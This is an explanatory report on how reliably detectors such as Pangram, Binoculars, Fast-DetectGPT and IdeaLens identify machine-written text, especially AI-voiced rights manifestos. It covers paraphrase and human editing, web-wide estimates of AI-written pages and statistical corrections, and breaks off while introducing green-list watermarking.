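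But the 9,687 texts are cleaner than a crawl. Desai and colleagues left out 2,002 other documents labelled human, including all non-English texts, machine-translated spam, and old web snippets with AI summaries attached. They had good reason to distrust those labels, but a crawl contains many such pages. When they developed the prompt on about 5,500 documents from 13 datasets, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human prose as machine-written, compared with 0.10% of the cleaned English set. The choice of human texts probably explains much of that gap.

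Accuracy also depends on which model does the classifying. On a sample of 860 documents that also included mixed cases, GPT-4o (2024) reached 55% accuracy on prose and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. Some recent but cheaper models did badly on the full set. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite classified 18% of human texts as AI, and Nemotron 3.5 missed 44% of wholly AI texts.

One of the twelve authors, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram Labs, which provided free use of its detector. That is a conflict of interest in a study that rates Pangram highly, though the main finding, that models anyone can use matched Pangram's detector at a lower price, doesn't obviously help the company. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents, averaging 751 words each, at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. At those rates, checking the 45,000 passages left at the end of the search example with 90% precision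 would cost about $1,200 and $17,000 respectively, if the passages were of similar length.

Prompted models can treat a text's statements about itself as evidence of who wrote it, a weakness that would matter particularly for rights claims. In 9.5% of its explanations of wholly human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it was written before language models existed. Dates were rarely decisive, however, since changing every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents altered at most four of each leading model's verdicts, no more than rerunning the same prompt did. The experiment did not test an equivalent change to "I am an AI". A model might take that sentence as evidence of machine authorship and so misclassify a person's satire.

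### What makes untouched text hard to classify

Short posts give a detector less evidence. If the first text in the Fast-DetectGPT example ran to forty words with the same mix of choices, its score would double from 1.4 to 2.8, because its distance from the mean grows fourfold and the standard deviation only twofold. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, derive a general limit. When sentences are independent of each other, the number that even the best possible detector needs grows at least in proportion to

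ln(1 / (1 − *A*)) / ((1 − *a*)² *d*²)

*A* is the target accuracy, the chance that the detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one. *a* is the share of sentences in machine text that look human, and *d* is the statistical distance between the way models and people write sentences. If 30% of the sentences in a machine text could equally have been written by a person, such as "Thank you for your letter", the detector needs about twice as many sentences as it would if none could. If *d* is half as large for a newer model, the detector needs four times as many.

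Detectors need even more text when sentences depend on those before them, so a manifesto that repeats one theme may contain less evidence than its length suggests. The typical Moltbook post is 69 words long, less than a tenth the length of the average document in Desai and colleagues' corpus.

Genre affects both kinds of error. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors identified machine-written recipes more easily than stories or news. Pangram lists poetry as a difficult genre in its account of version 3.3, released in May 2026. The Reddit personas' prose, with its short lines and repeated images, may be closer to poetry than to the essays and news on which detectors do best.

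Languages other than English remain a problem even for good detectors. On the same set of non-English machine texts, Pangram 4 caught 70.8% and the open detector in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* caught 36.3%. Translation can also cause false positives. On human texts that had been through Google Translate, Pangram 3.3 had a slightly higher false positive rate than its predecessor. A detector could therefore flag a plea for AI rights as machine-written when a person wrote it in Portuguese and posted a machine translation.

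A detector may also have to classify text from a model that didn't exist when the detector was trained. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, cites a test of seven detectors in which, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate fell as low as zero on unfamiliar subjects and models. The best current systems seem more robust. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories that appeared after the detectors' training data ended than on the fiction in their main corpus. Developers have had plenty of time to collect examples from ChatGPT 4o, the usual source of the 2025 Reddit manifestos, but posts from models only a few weeks old are more likely to go undetected.

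Persona prompts change a model's style without anyone editing the result. The closest test of how this affects detection, published by Epoch AI in July 2026, compared AI text from a basic prompt of a few words with AI text that imitated a particular author. The three detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) rarely flagged human writing but sometimes missed the imitations. A user who has spent months shaping a persona's voice may be asking for something similar, although a persona copied from other chatbots' output could be easier to recognise than an imitation of a real novelist.

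Kirichenko's own experiment shows that even rewording a model's instructions can change the score its text receives. He had models from four families write Russian texts on 45 tasks, varying only the wording of each task. Some versions told the model to avoid typical features of machine writing. The rewording lowered the average machine-likeness score on three measures and raised it on a fourth, which used a language model as judge. Two detectors can therefore disagree about a persona's posts because they respond to different features, and agreement between them would be stronger evidence than a high score from either alone.

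Formatting also affected detectors' verdicts. When Kirichenko removed emphasis markers and left the words unchanged, the verdict on one text changed from a confident "machine" to "human" with every model he could apply to it. Common Crawl's plain-text files lose such formatting, so a detector might give different verdicts on a Reddit-style manifesto and its plain-text copy in the crawl.

### What a test on rights claims would need

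The eight categories in RAID and the 24 datasets that Desai and colleagues used don't include a set of manifestos, mystical prose or texts in an AI's voice. Several of the datasets contain fiction, and some of the stories may have robot narrators, but no separate error rate is available for them. Until someone measures that rate, the figures for essays and news are the best guide, and a cautious researcher would assume that detectors do worse on rights claims.

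A useful test would start with texts known to be written by humans. Robot monologues from twentieth-century novels qualify, but frontier models may recognise them from their training data, so the test should also include new pieces written under supervision, some in the style of the Reddit personas. If a detector flagged none of about 300 such texts, its false positive rate would probably be below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 texts with no false positives.

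The machine texts should come from several model families, including very recent ones, and from prompts that include direct requests for a plea, open questions and long persona files. They should match the human texts in length, subject, language and source format. In Kirichenko's corpus, the source of a text alone was enough to separate human from machine almost perfectly, so a detector could score well by recognising a website's layout. Processing every text with the same extraction used for a crawl's plain-text files would remove some of these clues.

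Finally, the test should include pairs of texts that make the same argument in different voices, one as "I, an AI" and the other as a person writing about AIs. If a human wrote both and the detector flags only the first, it is responding to the claim of being an AI and not to the prose. Machine-written pairs would show whether a model's text is harder to detect when the speaker doesn't claim to be an AI.

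## What paraphrase and human editing do to detectors

A detector is correct to flag an AI-written rights claim that a model has paraphrased, because a model also chose the new words. If a person retells the claim in their own words, the detector is correct to label the retelling human, even though the ideas came from a model, because it classifies only the wording.

A person may also write their own plea and ask a model to polish it. Researchers use different definitions of how much the model must change before the result counts as machine prose. Their tests used essays, news, fiction, research abstracts and web text, not rights claims.

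### Machine text that a model paraphrases

In 2023 paraphrase seemed to defeat detection almost entirely. Krishna, Song and colleagues trained a paraphraser, DIPPER, on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels (*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, 2023). Its settings control how many words it changes and how far it reorders the content. They had GPT-2 continue Wikipedia passages, paraphrased each result once, and set every detector to flag 1% of human texts. DetectGPT, a forerunner of Fast-DetectGPT, caught 70.3% of the original outputs, 28.7% after the lightest paraphrase and 4.6% after the heaviest.

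DetectGPT was a weak detector by present standards. It detected none of the GPT-3.5 text at that threshold, even before paraphrase. Paraphrasing GPT-2 text raised the detection rate of RankGen, another system in the test, from 13.5% to 28.5%.

Detectors that catch more machine text to begin with lose less to paraphrase. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested nine detectors on DIPPER paraphrases from the RAID benchmark, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. Binoculars caught 74% of machine texts before paraphrase and 68% after, and one version of Fast-DetectGPT went from 69% to 59%. A simple detector based on average token probability fell from 21% to 6%. Length mattered more than paraphrase for Fast-DetectGPT, which caught 72% of full-length texts but only 32% of texts cut to 50 words, which is not much shorter than the typical Moltbook post.

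Shill and Nandi also computed AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. After paraphrase, AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, although all nine caught fewer machine texts at the fixed threshold. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose human texts have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, so a threshold of 9.9 flags 1% of them. Before paraphrase, 70 of 100 machine texts score 12 and the other 30 score 2. The detector catches 70, and its AUROC is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. After paraphrase, 60 score 12 and 40 score 8. The detector catches only 60, but its AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, because the texts it misses now score higher than most human ones. In a crawl, true cases are rare and the threshold has to be strict, so the detection rate is more useful than AUROC.

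Paraphrase seems to have almost no effect on a few detectors. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to rewrite machine texts three times so that they sounded more human. A classifier built on the language model RoBERTa still flagged 95% of them, though by the study's measure only 13.1% of the events in the texts survived.

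Both figures need careful interpretation. The event measure divides the number of verbs that two versions share by the number of distinct verbs across both, so replacing "discover" with "reveal" counts as losing an event. The rewrites also contained about 18 verbs each and the study's machine texts about 50, so the overlap would have stayed below roughly 44% even if Mistral had introduced no new verbs. The classifier flagged 76.3% of human-written research abstracts at the same threshold, and a classifier that flags most formal writing will also flag most paraphrases. Raising the threshold until it flagged none of the abstracts cut its detection of machine text to 1.2%.

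Pangram 4's results are better evidence that a detector can withstand paraphrase. In a test in *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), Pangram 4 caught 95.1% of machine-written essays after DIPPER had paraphrased them. Its average false-positive rate on human texts from other benchmarks was 0.3%.

Evasion tools remain a bigger threat to detectors than ordinary paraphrase. Shill and Nandi cite a test in which a model trained to evade detection cut the average detection rate to 0.1%. But people who post rights claims in an AI's name have little reason to use such tools, because they usually want readers to know that an AI is speaking. They are more likely to reword a manifesto incidentally, for example by moving a persona to another company's chatbot and asking for a new version.

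### Why the results conflict

The tests differ in detector, threshold and strength of rewriting.

| Test | Detector | False-positive rate | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, heaviest paraphrase | DetectGPT | 1% | 70.3% | 4.6% |
| Shill and Nandi | Binoculars | 1% | 74% | 68% |
| Cui and colleagues | Binoculars on cleaned text | 0.1% | 75.5% | 45.9% |
| Creanga and Dinu, three rewrites | RoBERTa classifier | 76.3% on research abstracts | 100% | 95% |

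The two tests of Binoculars used the same benchmark and found nearly the same detection rate on untouched text, but their rates on paraphrased text differ by 22 points. Cui and colleagues tested only about 50 paraphrased texts, so chance may explain part of the gap. Their threshold was also ten times stricter. Paraphrase probably moves many texts from well above the looser threshold to just above it, so the stricter one misses them.

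The kind of rewriting matters as well as the amount. In Shill and Nandi's test, replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms reduced Binoculars' detection rate to 30%, much lower than its rate after a full paraphrase. A paraphrasing model picks words that are probable in context, as the original model did, whereas a substituted synonym is often less probable and raises the text's surprisal towards the human range. The detection rates of the two trained classifiers in the test fell far less, because these classifiers depend less on the probability of individual words.

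### Human text that a model polishes

Some people who write about AI rights will draft their own essay and ask a chatbot to improve it. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a benchmark that includes this case. Four small open models wrote new texts to match 1,800 human ones (news, stories and web pages). Each model then rewrote both its own texts and the human ones. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

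| Detector | Text a model wrote | Model's text, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |

The detectors missed most of the rewritten human texts, even though a model produced the final wording in every column. The models may have kept many of the human phrases. Perrone and Romano link the gap to both the text's origin and how heavily the model changed it, but don't claim to have isolated either cause. The largest of the four models had 9 billion parameters, so detectors might perform quite differently on rewrites by a current commercial chatbot.

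Pangram 4, by contrast, often flags human text that a model has edited. In the tests by Rajendhran and colleagues, it flagged 54.6% of human essays after a model made minor corrections, and 94.3% after a model rewrote them while keeping their content. On another benchmark, it flagged 42.8% of human documents that a model had paraphrased. Older detectors can make the same error. Shill and Nandi cite work by Saha and Feizi in which GLTR, a tool from 2019, wrongly flagged 6.8% of human texts before light editing by a model and 40.9% afterward.

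Whether a flag on a polished essay is an error depends on how much the model changed. After a full rewrite, the text is machine prose and the flag is correct, though the argument is the person's own. After minor corrections, most of the wording is still human and the essay doesn't meet the definition of AI-authored self-advocacy. Pangram has a separate label, "AI-assisted", for partly edited text, but the 54.6% figure doesn't show it separately, because Rajendhran and colleagues counted a text as AI if its AI share plus half its AI-assisted share was at least 0.5. An essay that Pangram labelled AI-assisted throughout, perhaps accurately, therefore counted as AI. Researchers who use Pangram on rights claims should report all three labels.

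Human posts corrected by a chatbot could outnumber machine-written ones in a search's results. In the earlier example, models wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and the detector catches 97% of machine texts and wrongly flags 0.03% of untouched human ones. If 1,000 of the 9,900 human authors had a chatbot correct their grammar, and the detector flagged 54.6% of those posts, it would return 97 machine-written posts, 546 corrected human posts and about 3 untouched ones. Its precision would drop from 97% to about 15%.

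Most tests can't reveal this kind of error, because they alter only the machine texts and compare them with clean human writing. Shill and Nandi altered both. In one comparison, they used texts that software had translated into another language and back. When only the machine texts were translated, the detector RADAR's AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.96. When the human texts were translated too, it fell to 0.55, little better than guessing, and RADAR flagged 37% of the human documents. It was apparently responding to traces of translation. Across two benchmarks and 162 combinations of detector and alteration, AUROC appeared to improve in 39, but none of the 39 showed a significant gain once the human texts were altered in the same way.

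Invisible characters caused even more false flags. After Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width spaces, a detector based on average token probability flagged 98% of human texts in one benchmark and all of those in the other. Removing the spaces brought the 98% back down to 1%, so researchers should strip invisible characters from every page in a crawl before scoring it.

### Machine text that a person edits

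There is much less evidence on human editors than on paraphrasing software. Bao and colleagues hired five annotators to revise 250 machine-written texts, 50 each, for Humanize-16K, the benchmark on which they tested their Triospect detection framework. Three annotators had professional expertise in English, two had a background in computer science, and all were native speakers of Chinese. They replaced words with synonyms, changed sentence structure and reordered sentences within paragraphs, in equal proportion, until they had changed more than half of the original. Another annotator checked a tenth of the texts for meaning and fluency.

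Fast-DetectGPT still identified the human-edited texts with high accuracy and failed mainly on texts that commercial "humanizing" tools had rewritten. Across all altered texts in the benchmark, its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 81% to 31%, but human edits account for only about 6% of those texts, so the overall drop is a poor measure of the effect of human editing.

Unlike a user editing a chatbot's manifesto, the annotators also had to make set types of change and keep the meaning, which may have left much of the model's phrasing and structure in place. Kirichenko's literature review is less favourable to detectors. It cites a test by Artemova and colleagues in which experts edited about 6,500 machine texts and made them harder to detect, while text edited by a model still didn't pass as human. Experts who can change whatever sounds artificial may well remove more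 of the evidence than annotators limited to set types of change.

Editing for personal style has a smaller effect than the editor might expect. In an experiment by Baumler and colleagues with 81 participants, editing moved machine text towards the participant's own style by about half a standard deviation, but the edited text stayed closer to the model's style than to the same person's unaided writing. A detector may therefore still recognise an AI persona's plea for rights after someone has revised it to sound like their own writing.

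### Detecting ideas instead of wording

After a text has been completely reworded, the ideas may be the only part that still comes from the AI. IdeaLens, Rajendhran and colleagues' detector, tries to recognise those ideas without using the wording. A language model first reduces the document to an outline. Each item has a role, such as "claim" or "rebuttal", and a short description of what the author said there. A classifier then uses the outline to estimate the probability that an AI came up with the ideas.

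Training such a classifier is difficult because no large dataset records who came up with each text's ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues used a million web documents that Pangram had labelled as entirely human-written or entirely AI-written, and assumed that the ideas came from whoever wrote the prose. They also had a model paraphrase every training outline so that the classifier couldn't learn from leftover human phrasing. As a control, they trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels.

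IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents a model wrote from only a topic, but just 6.8% of those it wrote from a full outline of a human-written document. ProseLens flagged 86.5% of the documents written from these human outlines, and Pangram 4 flagged 92.4%. When the outlines came from AI-written documents, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% at every level of detail, so the drop wasn't just a response to longer prompts.

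To test the reverse case, 17 computer science students and faculty members wrote 50 stories by hand from outlines of stories by GPT-5.6 Sol, without seeing the model's text. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these TwiceTold stories (95% confidence interval 54% to 79%), Pangram 4 flagged 8% and ProseLens flagged none. Character names typical of AI fiction, such as Mara, probably caused Pangram's four flags. The 16 stories that IdeaLens missed mostly had fantasy or speculative elements, and their writers had generally added events or details of their own.

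For comparison with general-purpose models, the table gives accuracy on the two mixed cases in the 860-document sample that Desai and colleagues used.

| Model or detector | Human prose, AI ideas: prose | Human prose, AI ideas: ideas | AI prose, human ideas: prose | AI prose, human ideas: ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 98% | 81.2% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 64% | 77.5% | 95.9% |
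| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96% | 72% | 79.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 30% | 76.9% | 98.0% |
| IdeaLens | – | 68% | – | 93.4% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 96% | – | – | – |

The figures for AI ideas in human prose come from the 50 TwiceTold stories. Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas in 49 of them and Argon in 15. Even 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, and all the texts are short stories that follow a plan closely. On the full corpus, three leading models reached 89% to 90% accuracy on ideas and IdeaLens reached 87%. Desai and colleagues averaged the four combinations of human and AI authorship equally, so the same 50 stories make up a quarter of each score, and each story moves it by about half a point. A difference of four to six stories would be enough to produce the three models' lead over IdeaLens.

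Accuracy on the prose of polished human texts was lower, partly because of what the benchmarks count as AI prose. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, however light the edit. The lightest edits in one of their datasets changed a median of 2% of the words, so a model that judged such a text to be human was marked wrong. Pangram applies the AI-assisted label only above a certain amount of editing, and the team left its score blank for this case because the definitions conflict. But some errors were real. When Opus 5.5 argued from a date in a polished text that the text predated language models, its accuracy on prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%.

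### Whose ideas are in a rights claim?

Idea detection is likely to be less reliable on rights claims than on these stories. Rajendhran and colleagues trained IdeaLens on English documents of at least 500 words, so its range includes long blog manifestos but not most Moltbook posts, which are far too short. IdeaLens also caught only 51% to 79% of stories from four models released after its training data ended, compared with 97% for older models.

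IdeaLens relies on features that may be misleading for this genre. It tends to classify ideas as AI when their details could apply to almost anything, when their claims go beyond the evidence, or when they leave out costs and open problems. Manifestos often have these features whether a human or an AI wrote them. IdeaLens could therefore classify a human activist's demand that "every mind deserves continuity" as AI. It might classify an AI persona's plea as human if the plea mentions particular conversations, dates and disappointments from months of chats with a user.

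A more basic problem is that people and models use the same arguments. Models learned to talk about memory, deletion and personal identity from human philosophy and fiction, and some people now learn the same arguments from chatbots. If a blogger compares deleting a persona to burning a diary, she may have got the comparison from a model, a novel or her own experience, and the outline of her argument would be the same in each case.

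The ideas in a claim can also come from more than one source. If a user's prompt already contains the thesis and the model supplies only the reasons, IdeaLens would probably still flag the reply, since it flagged nearly all documents that a model wrote when given only a topic. If the user and the model then revise the argument together over several weeks, neither "human" nor "AI" describes the result. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that their binary labels don't suit such texts.

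Rajendhran and colleagues also discuss a dispute over an August 2026 *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller. Pangram flagged it as entirely AI-generated, and Druckenmiller readily said that he had used AI. The editor defended the op-ed as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. IdeaLens gave a 98.3% probability that the ideas came from an AI, above its threshold of 86.3%, but Rajendhran and colleagues caution that this is a prediction and not direct evidence of how he wrote the piece. Chat logs could have provided such evidence, but the editor offered none. Similarly, a person who posts a chatbot's plea for AI rights might sincerely agree with every word, but that agreement wouldn't show where the ideas came from.

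## Estimating how much of the material is machine-written

Researchers can estimate how much of a large collection is machine-written even with a detector too unreliable to judge a single post. They need to know how often it errs on machine text and on human text, but not which posts it got wrong. Over thousands of posts, these errors occur in fairly steady proportions, so researchers can take the number of flagged posts, subtract the expected false flags, and add the expected misses.

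Let *p* be the true share of machine-written posts and *q* the share that the detector flags. TPR and FPR are its true-positive and false-positive rates. The flagged posts are the machine-written ones it catches plus the human ones it wrongly flags:

*q* = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a poor detector catches 60% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. If it flags 30% of a random sample of 10,000 posts, the estimated machine-written share is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 40%. At that share, the detector has missed about 1,600 machine-written posts and wrongly flagged about 600 human ones. Its result for any single post is therefore weak evidence, but sampling error would move the overall estimate by only about two percentage points either way.

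The correction works only if the error rates are right for the collection under study, and benchmark rates often aren't. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* set the threshold of Open Pangram, the free EditLens model, so that the model flagged 1% of English human texts in a benchmark. On crawls from before 2022, when nearly every flag must have been an error, the model flagged 4.5% of pages in English only and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered some of them. If a mixed-language collection contained no machine text, a correction that assumed the model flags 90% of machine text and 1% of human text would estimate that about 31% of the collection was machine-written.

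An inflated true-positive rate makes the estimate of machine-written material too low. Some of the benchmark texts came from the same dataset as Open Pangram's training examples. Including them would have raised its measured true-positive rate on English text from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the final estimate by roughly a fifth.

### Pew's count of English web pages

In August 2026 Pew Research Center published its count of flagged pages without this correction. Its sample of 490,000 English pages came from 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. Pew counted a page as showing signs of AI authorship if Open Pangram scored it at 0.2 or higher. This low threshold includes pages edited with AI as well as generated ones. Pew chose it to closely match the results of the commercial Pangram 3.3.

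The detector flagged about 1% of pages in the early crawls and 10% in July 2026. In the 2026 crawls it flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

As a check, Pew ran 62,370 pages from seven crawls through Pangram 3.3. The two models agreed on 96% of pages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

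Two detectors that call nearly every page human will agree on most pages by chance. The figures here imply chance agreement of about 90%. If both models flagged the same share of pages as machine-written, each flagged about 5.5%, and both flagged slightly under half of the pages that at least one flagged. Their overall percentages were still reasonably close because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. But both models come from the same company, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Open Pangram and the later Pangram 4 tend to miss the same texts, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between unrelated detectors.

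Many pages in a 2026 crawl are older than ChatGPT, so Pew also looked at pages published after ChatGPT's release. The detector flagged 35% of these in the July 2026 crawl. That figure leaves out the 85% to 90% of pages with no publication date in their HTML. Pages with a date probably come from news sites and blogs more often than from forums or shops. The 35% is based on at most about 1,500 pages, which is enough to keep sampling error to a few percentage points, but a larger sample of dated pages would not correct for leaving out the undated ones.

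If the detector flags 35% of all recent pages and 1% of older ones, recent pages must make up about 26% of the crawl to produce the overall figure of 10% (0.26 × 35% + 0.74 × 1% ≈ 10%). Their share is probably larger, since ChatGPT was released nearly four years ago. If so, the detector flags undated recent pages less often than dated ones, and 35% is too high for recent pages in general.

### Why other estimates differ

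Pew pointed to a similar result from Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they sampled English pages from the Internet Archive and took the oldest stored copy of each. They used that copy's date to estimate when the page was published, rather than relying on dates in the HTML. They then ran Pangram 3 on each page's longest paragraph, if it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35% of new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

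The match with Pew is partly a coincidence. Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers pages new in the first half of 2025, while Pew's covers pages dated from December 2022 to July 2026. Machine text was rare at the start of that period, so Pew's overall share of 35% implies a higher share among the newest dated pages.

An even narrower sample gives a higher figure. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), a study by the search-marketing firm Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl that had publication dates and markup identifying them as articles. Graphite averaged the results of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, and counted an article as mainly AI-written if most of its text appeared to be. The AI-written share was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later. An earlier Graphite study, described in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed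 the web yet*, used only the Surfer detector, which had a false-positive rate of 4.2%. Its estimates of the share were on average 3.3 percentage points higher than those in the 2026 study.

Graphite measured its detectors' errors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT and on 2,000 articles from each of three recent models. The average false-positive rate was about 1.7% and the average miss rate about 1.1%, so correcting for these errors lowers the estimated AI share only from 49.9% to 49.6%. But the AI articles it tested were all unedited. If the detectors catch only 80% of the AI articles on real websites, the corrected share is about 62%.

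*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* covers all pages, old and new, in every language. It estimates from 5.1 million pages in 71 crawls that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The estimate uses a more elaborate form of the correction above, with separate error rates for different languages, lengths and kinds of website. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. This is consistent with Graphite's plateau, because the share among all pages can keep rising as new pages, half of them machine-written, are added to older pages written by people.

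Counting tokens gives yet another estimate. Desai and colleagues cite a finding by Jenna Russell and others, from *How Much Is an AI Token Worth?* (2026), that 31.1% of tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026 were labelled AI-generated. Longer pages count for more in this measure. If 20 of 100 pages are machine-written and have 1,000 tokens each, and the other 80 have 500 each, the machine-written share is 20% of pages but 33% of tokens. The quality filter could also raise or lower the share, depending on whether it removes more machine-written spam or more badly written human text.

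| Source | What it counts | Rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | English pages, July 2026 crawl | Score of 0.2 or more, uncorrected | 10% |
| Pew | Pages in that crawl dated after ChatGPT's release | Same | 35% |
| *The uneven rise* | Pages in all languages with 500 or more characters, August 2026 | Any AI generation or editing, corrected | 24% |
| *The uneven rise* | English-only pages in the same crawl | Same | 32.8% |
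| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | Longest paragraph generated or assisted | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mostly AI, mean of three detectors | 49.9% |
| Russell and others, cited by Desai and colleagues | Tokens in quality-filtered web text, August 2026 | Labelled AI-generated | 31.1% |

The hardest gap to explain is between 10% and 32.8%, since both figures describe English pages in crawls a month apart and both rely on Open Pangram. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* criticises Pew for reporting an uncorrected share, but correcting for a true-positive rate of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 1% raises Pew's 10% only to 12.6%. The choice of pages matters more, because only about 58% of the pages in the crawls had the 500 characters of main text that the other study required. If the shorter pages contain no machine text, 12.6% of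 all pages is about 22% of the longer ones. Pew's sample may also have included pages that mix English with another language, and including such pages would lower the 32.8% to about 28%. The remaining difference could come from Pew's threshold, which flagged fewer old pages and so probably missed more machine text, or from the menus left in its plain-text files.

These rules can classify the same rights claim differently. For example, a hypothetical forum page might contain a 100-word human introduction, a 300-word manifesto by a model and 600 words of human replies. Graphite would exclude the page because it isn't an article, and a majority rule would count it as human anyway. Dolezal and colleagues' method would probably count it as AI if the manifesto were a single paragraph. A token count would add only the manifesto, 30% of the page, to the machine total. To count the manifestos models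 have written, a researcher should therefore separate each post from its replies before running any detector.

### A worked estimate for rights posts

None of these estimates is specific to claims to AI rights. Pew breaks its results down by type of domain, and *The uneven rise* by domain, language and how well connected a site is, but neither does so by subject. The share for the whole web would be a poor substitute, because a search for first-person AI claims selects an unusual set of texts, and models might have written far more or far less than a quarter of them.

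Suppose a search finds 100,000 rights posts, of which models wrote 30,000, and a detector flags 90% of machine-written posts and 1% of human posts. It will flag 27,000 + 700 = 27,700 posts, or 27.7% of the total. The correction gives (0.277 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.30, which is the true share.

Now suppose that people edited many of the posts before publishing them, which cut the true-positive rate to 50%. The detector flags 15,000 machine-written posts and the same 700 human ones, or 15.7% of the total. A researcher who still assumes a 90% rate gets (0.157 − 0.01) / 0.89, or about 16.5%, little more than half the true share. The sampling error on 100,000 posts is only about a quarter of a percentage point, so the estimate would look very precise despite being wrong.

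The table adds some other cases. In every row the researcher assumes rates of 90% and 1%, whatever the real ones are.

| True share | Real TPR | Real FPR | Flagged | Corrected estimate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 1% | 27.7% | 30.0% | 97% |
| 30% | 50% | 1% | 15.7% | 16.5% | 96% |
| 30% | 90% | 5% | 30.5% | 33.1% | 89% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 48% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 34% |
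| 1% | 90% | 2% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 31% |

When the true share of machine-written text falls from 30% to 1%, precision drops from about 97% to 48% because of the lower base rate, but the corrected estimate of the share is still right.

An error in the assumed false-positive rate matters most when machine text is rare. If 30% of the posts are machine-written, a real rate of 5% instead of the assumed 1% adds about three points to the estimate. If only 1% are machine-written, a real rate of 2% doubles the estimate. A real rate of zero makes it negative, because the detector flags only 0.9% of the posts and the correction subtracts 1%. Missed machine texts matter at any share, because the estimate falls by nearly half if the detector misses nearly half of the texts it should catch.

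A researcher could measure the detector's false-positive rate on posts about AI rights from crawls before 2022, as *The uneven rise* did for ordinary pages. That rate might be too low for recent posts, because people have had years to pick up chatbots' phrasing. Duplicates left in the collection would also make the estimate less certain than one based on the same number of distinct posts, because a detector that misclassifies one manifesto will misclassify every copy.

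The true-positive rate is harder to measure because it depends on how heavily people edited the posts, which crawls don't record, so it is safer to report a range. If 15.7% of posts are flagged and the true-positive rate is between 50% and 90%, the machine-written share is between 16.5% and 30%. If the detector misses nothing, the share is (0.157 − 0.01) / 0.99, or 14.8%, which is the minimum however much editing took place. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) similarly set two detectors to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles, which the paper presents as a lower bound. Allowing for the false flags reduces that bound to about 4%.

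## Watermarks in generated text

A developer adds a watermark deliberately, unlike the unplanned habits of wording that detectors pick up, and anyone with the right key can test for it later. The watermark lies entirely in which of several acceptable words the model picked, not in hidden characters, so it survives copying and pasting, and most of it should survive a crawl's conversion of pages to plain text.

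Unlike detectors, watermarks let researchers estimate the false-positive rate without a test set of rights manifestos. A person without the key can match the pattern only by luck, and the odds are about the same for a manifesto as for an essay. But the test works only on text from providers that watermark their output, and it weakens as people or other models replace the words.

### The green-list method

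John Kirchenbauer and others published the green-list method in 2023. Before the model picks each token, a program combines a secret key with the previous token to produce a random-looking number. The program uses that number to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, with the rest. It then adds a fixed boost, δ, to the score of every green token, and the model picks a token in the usual way.

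If a green word and a red word are equally likely, a boost of 2 makes them 88% and 12% likely. If the red word starts at 99%, the boost lowers it only to about 93%. The watermark therefore builds up mainly where several words are likely.

To test a text, a program with the key splits it into tokens, works out the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model itself. If *g* of the *T* tokens are green, the score is

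*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

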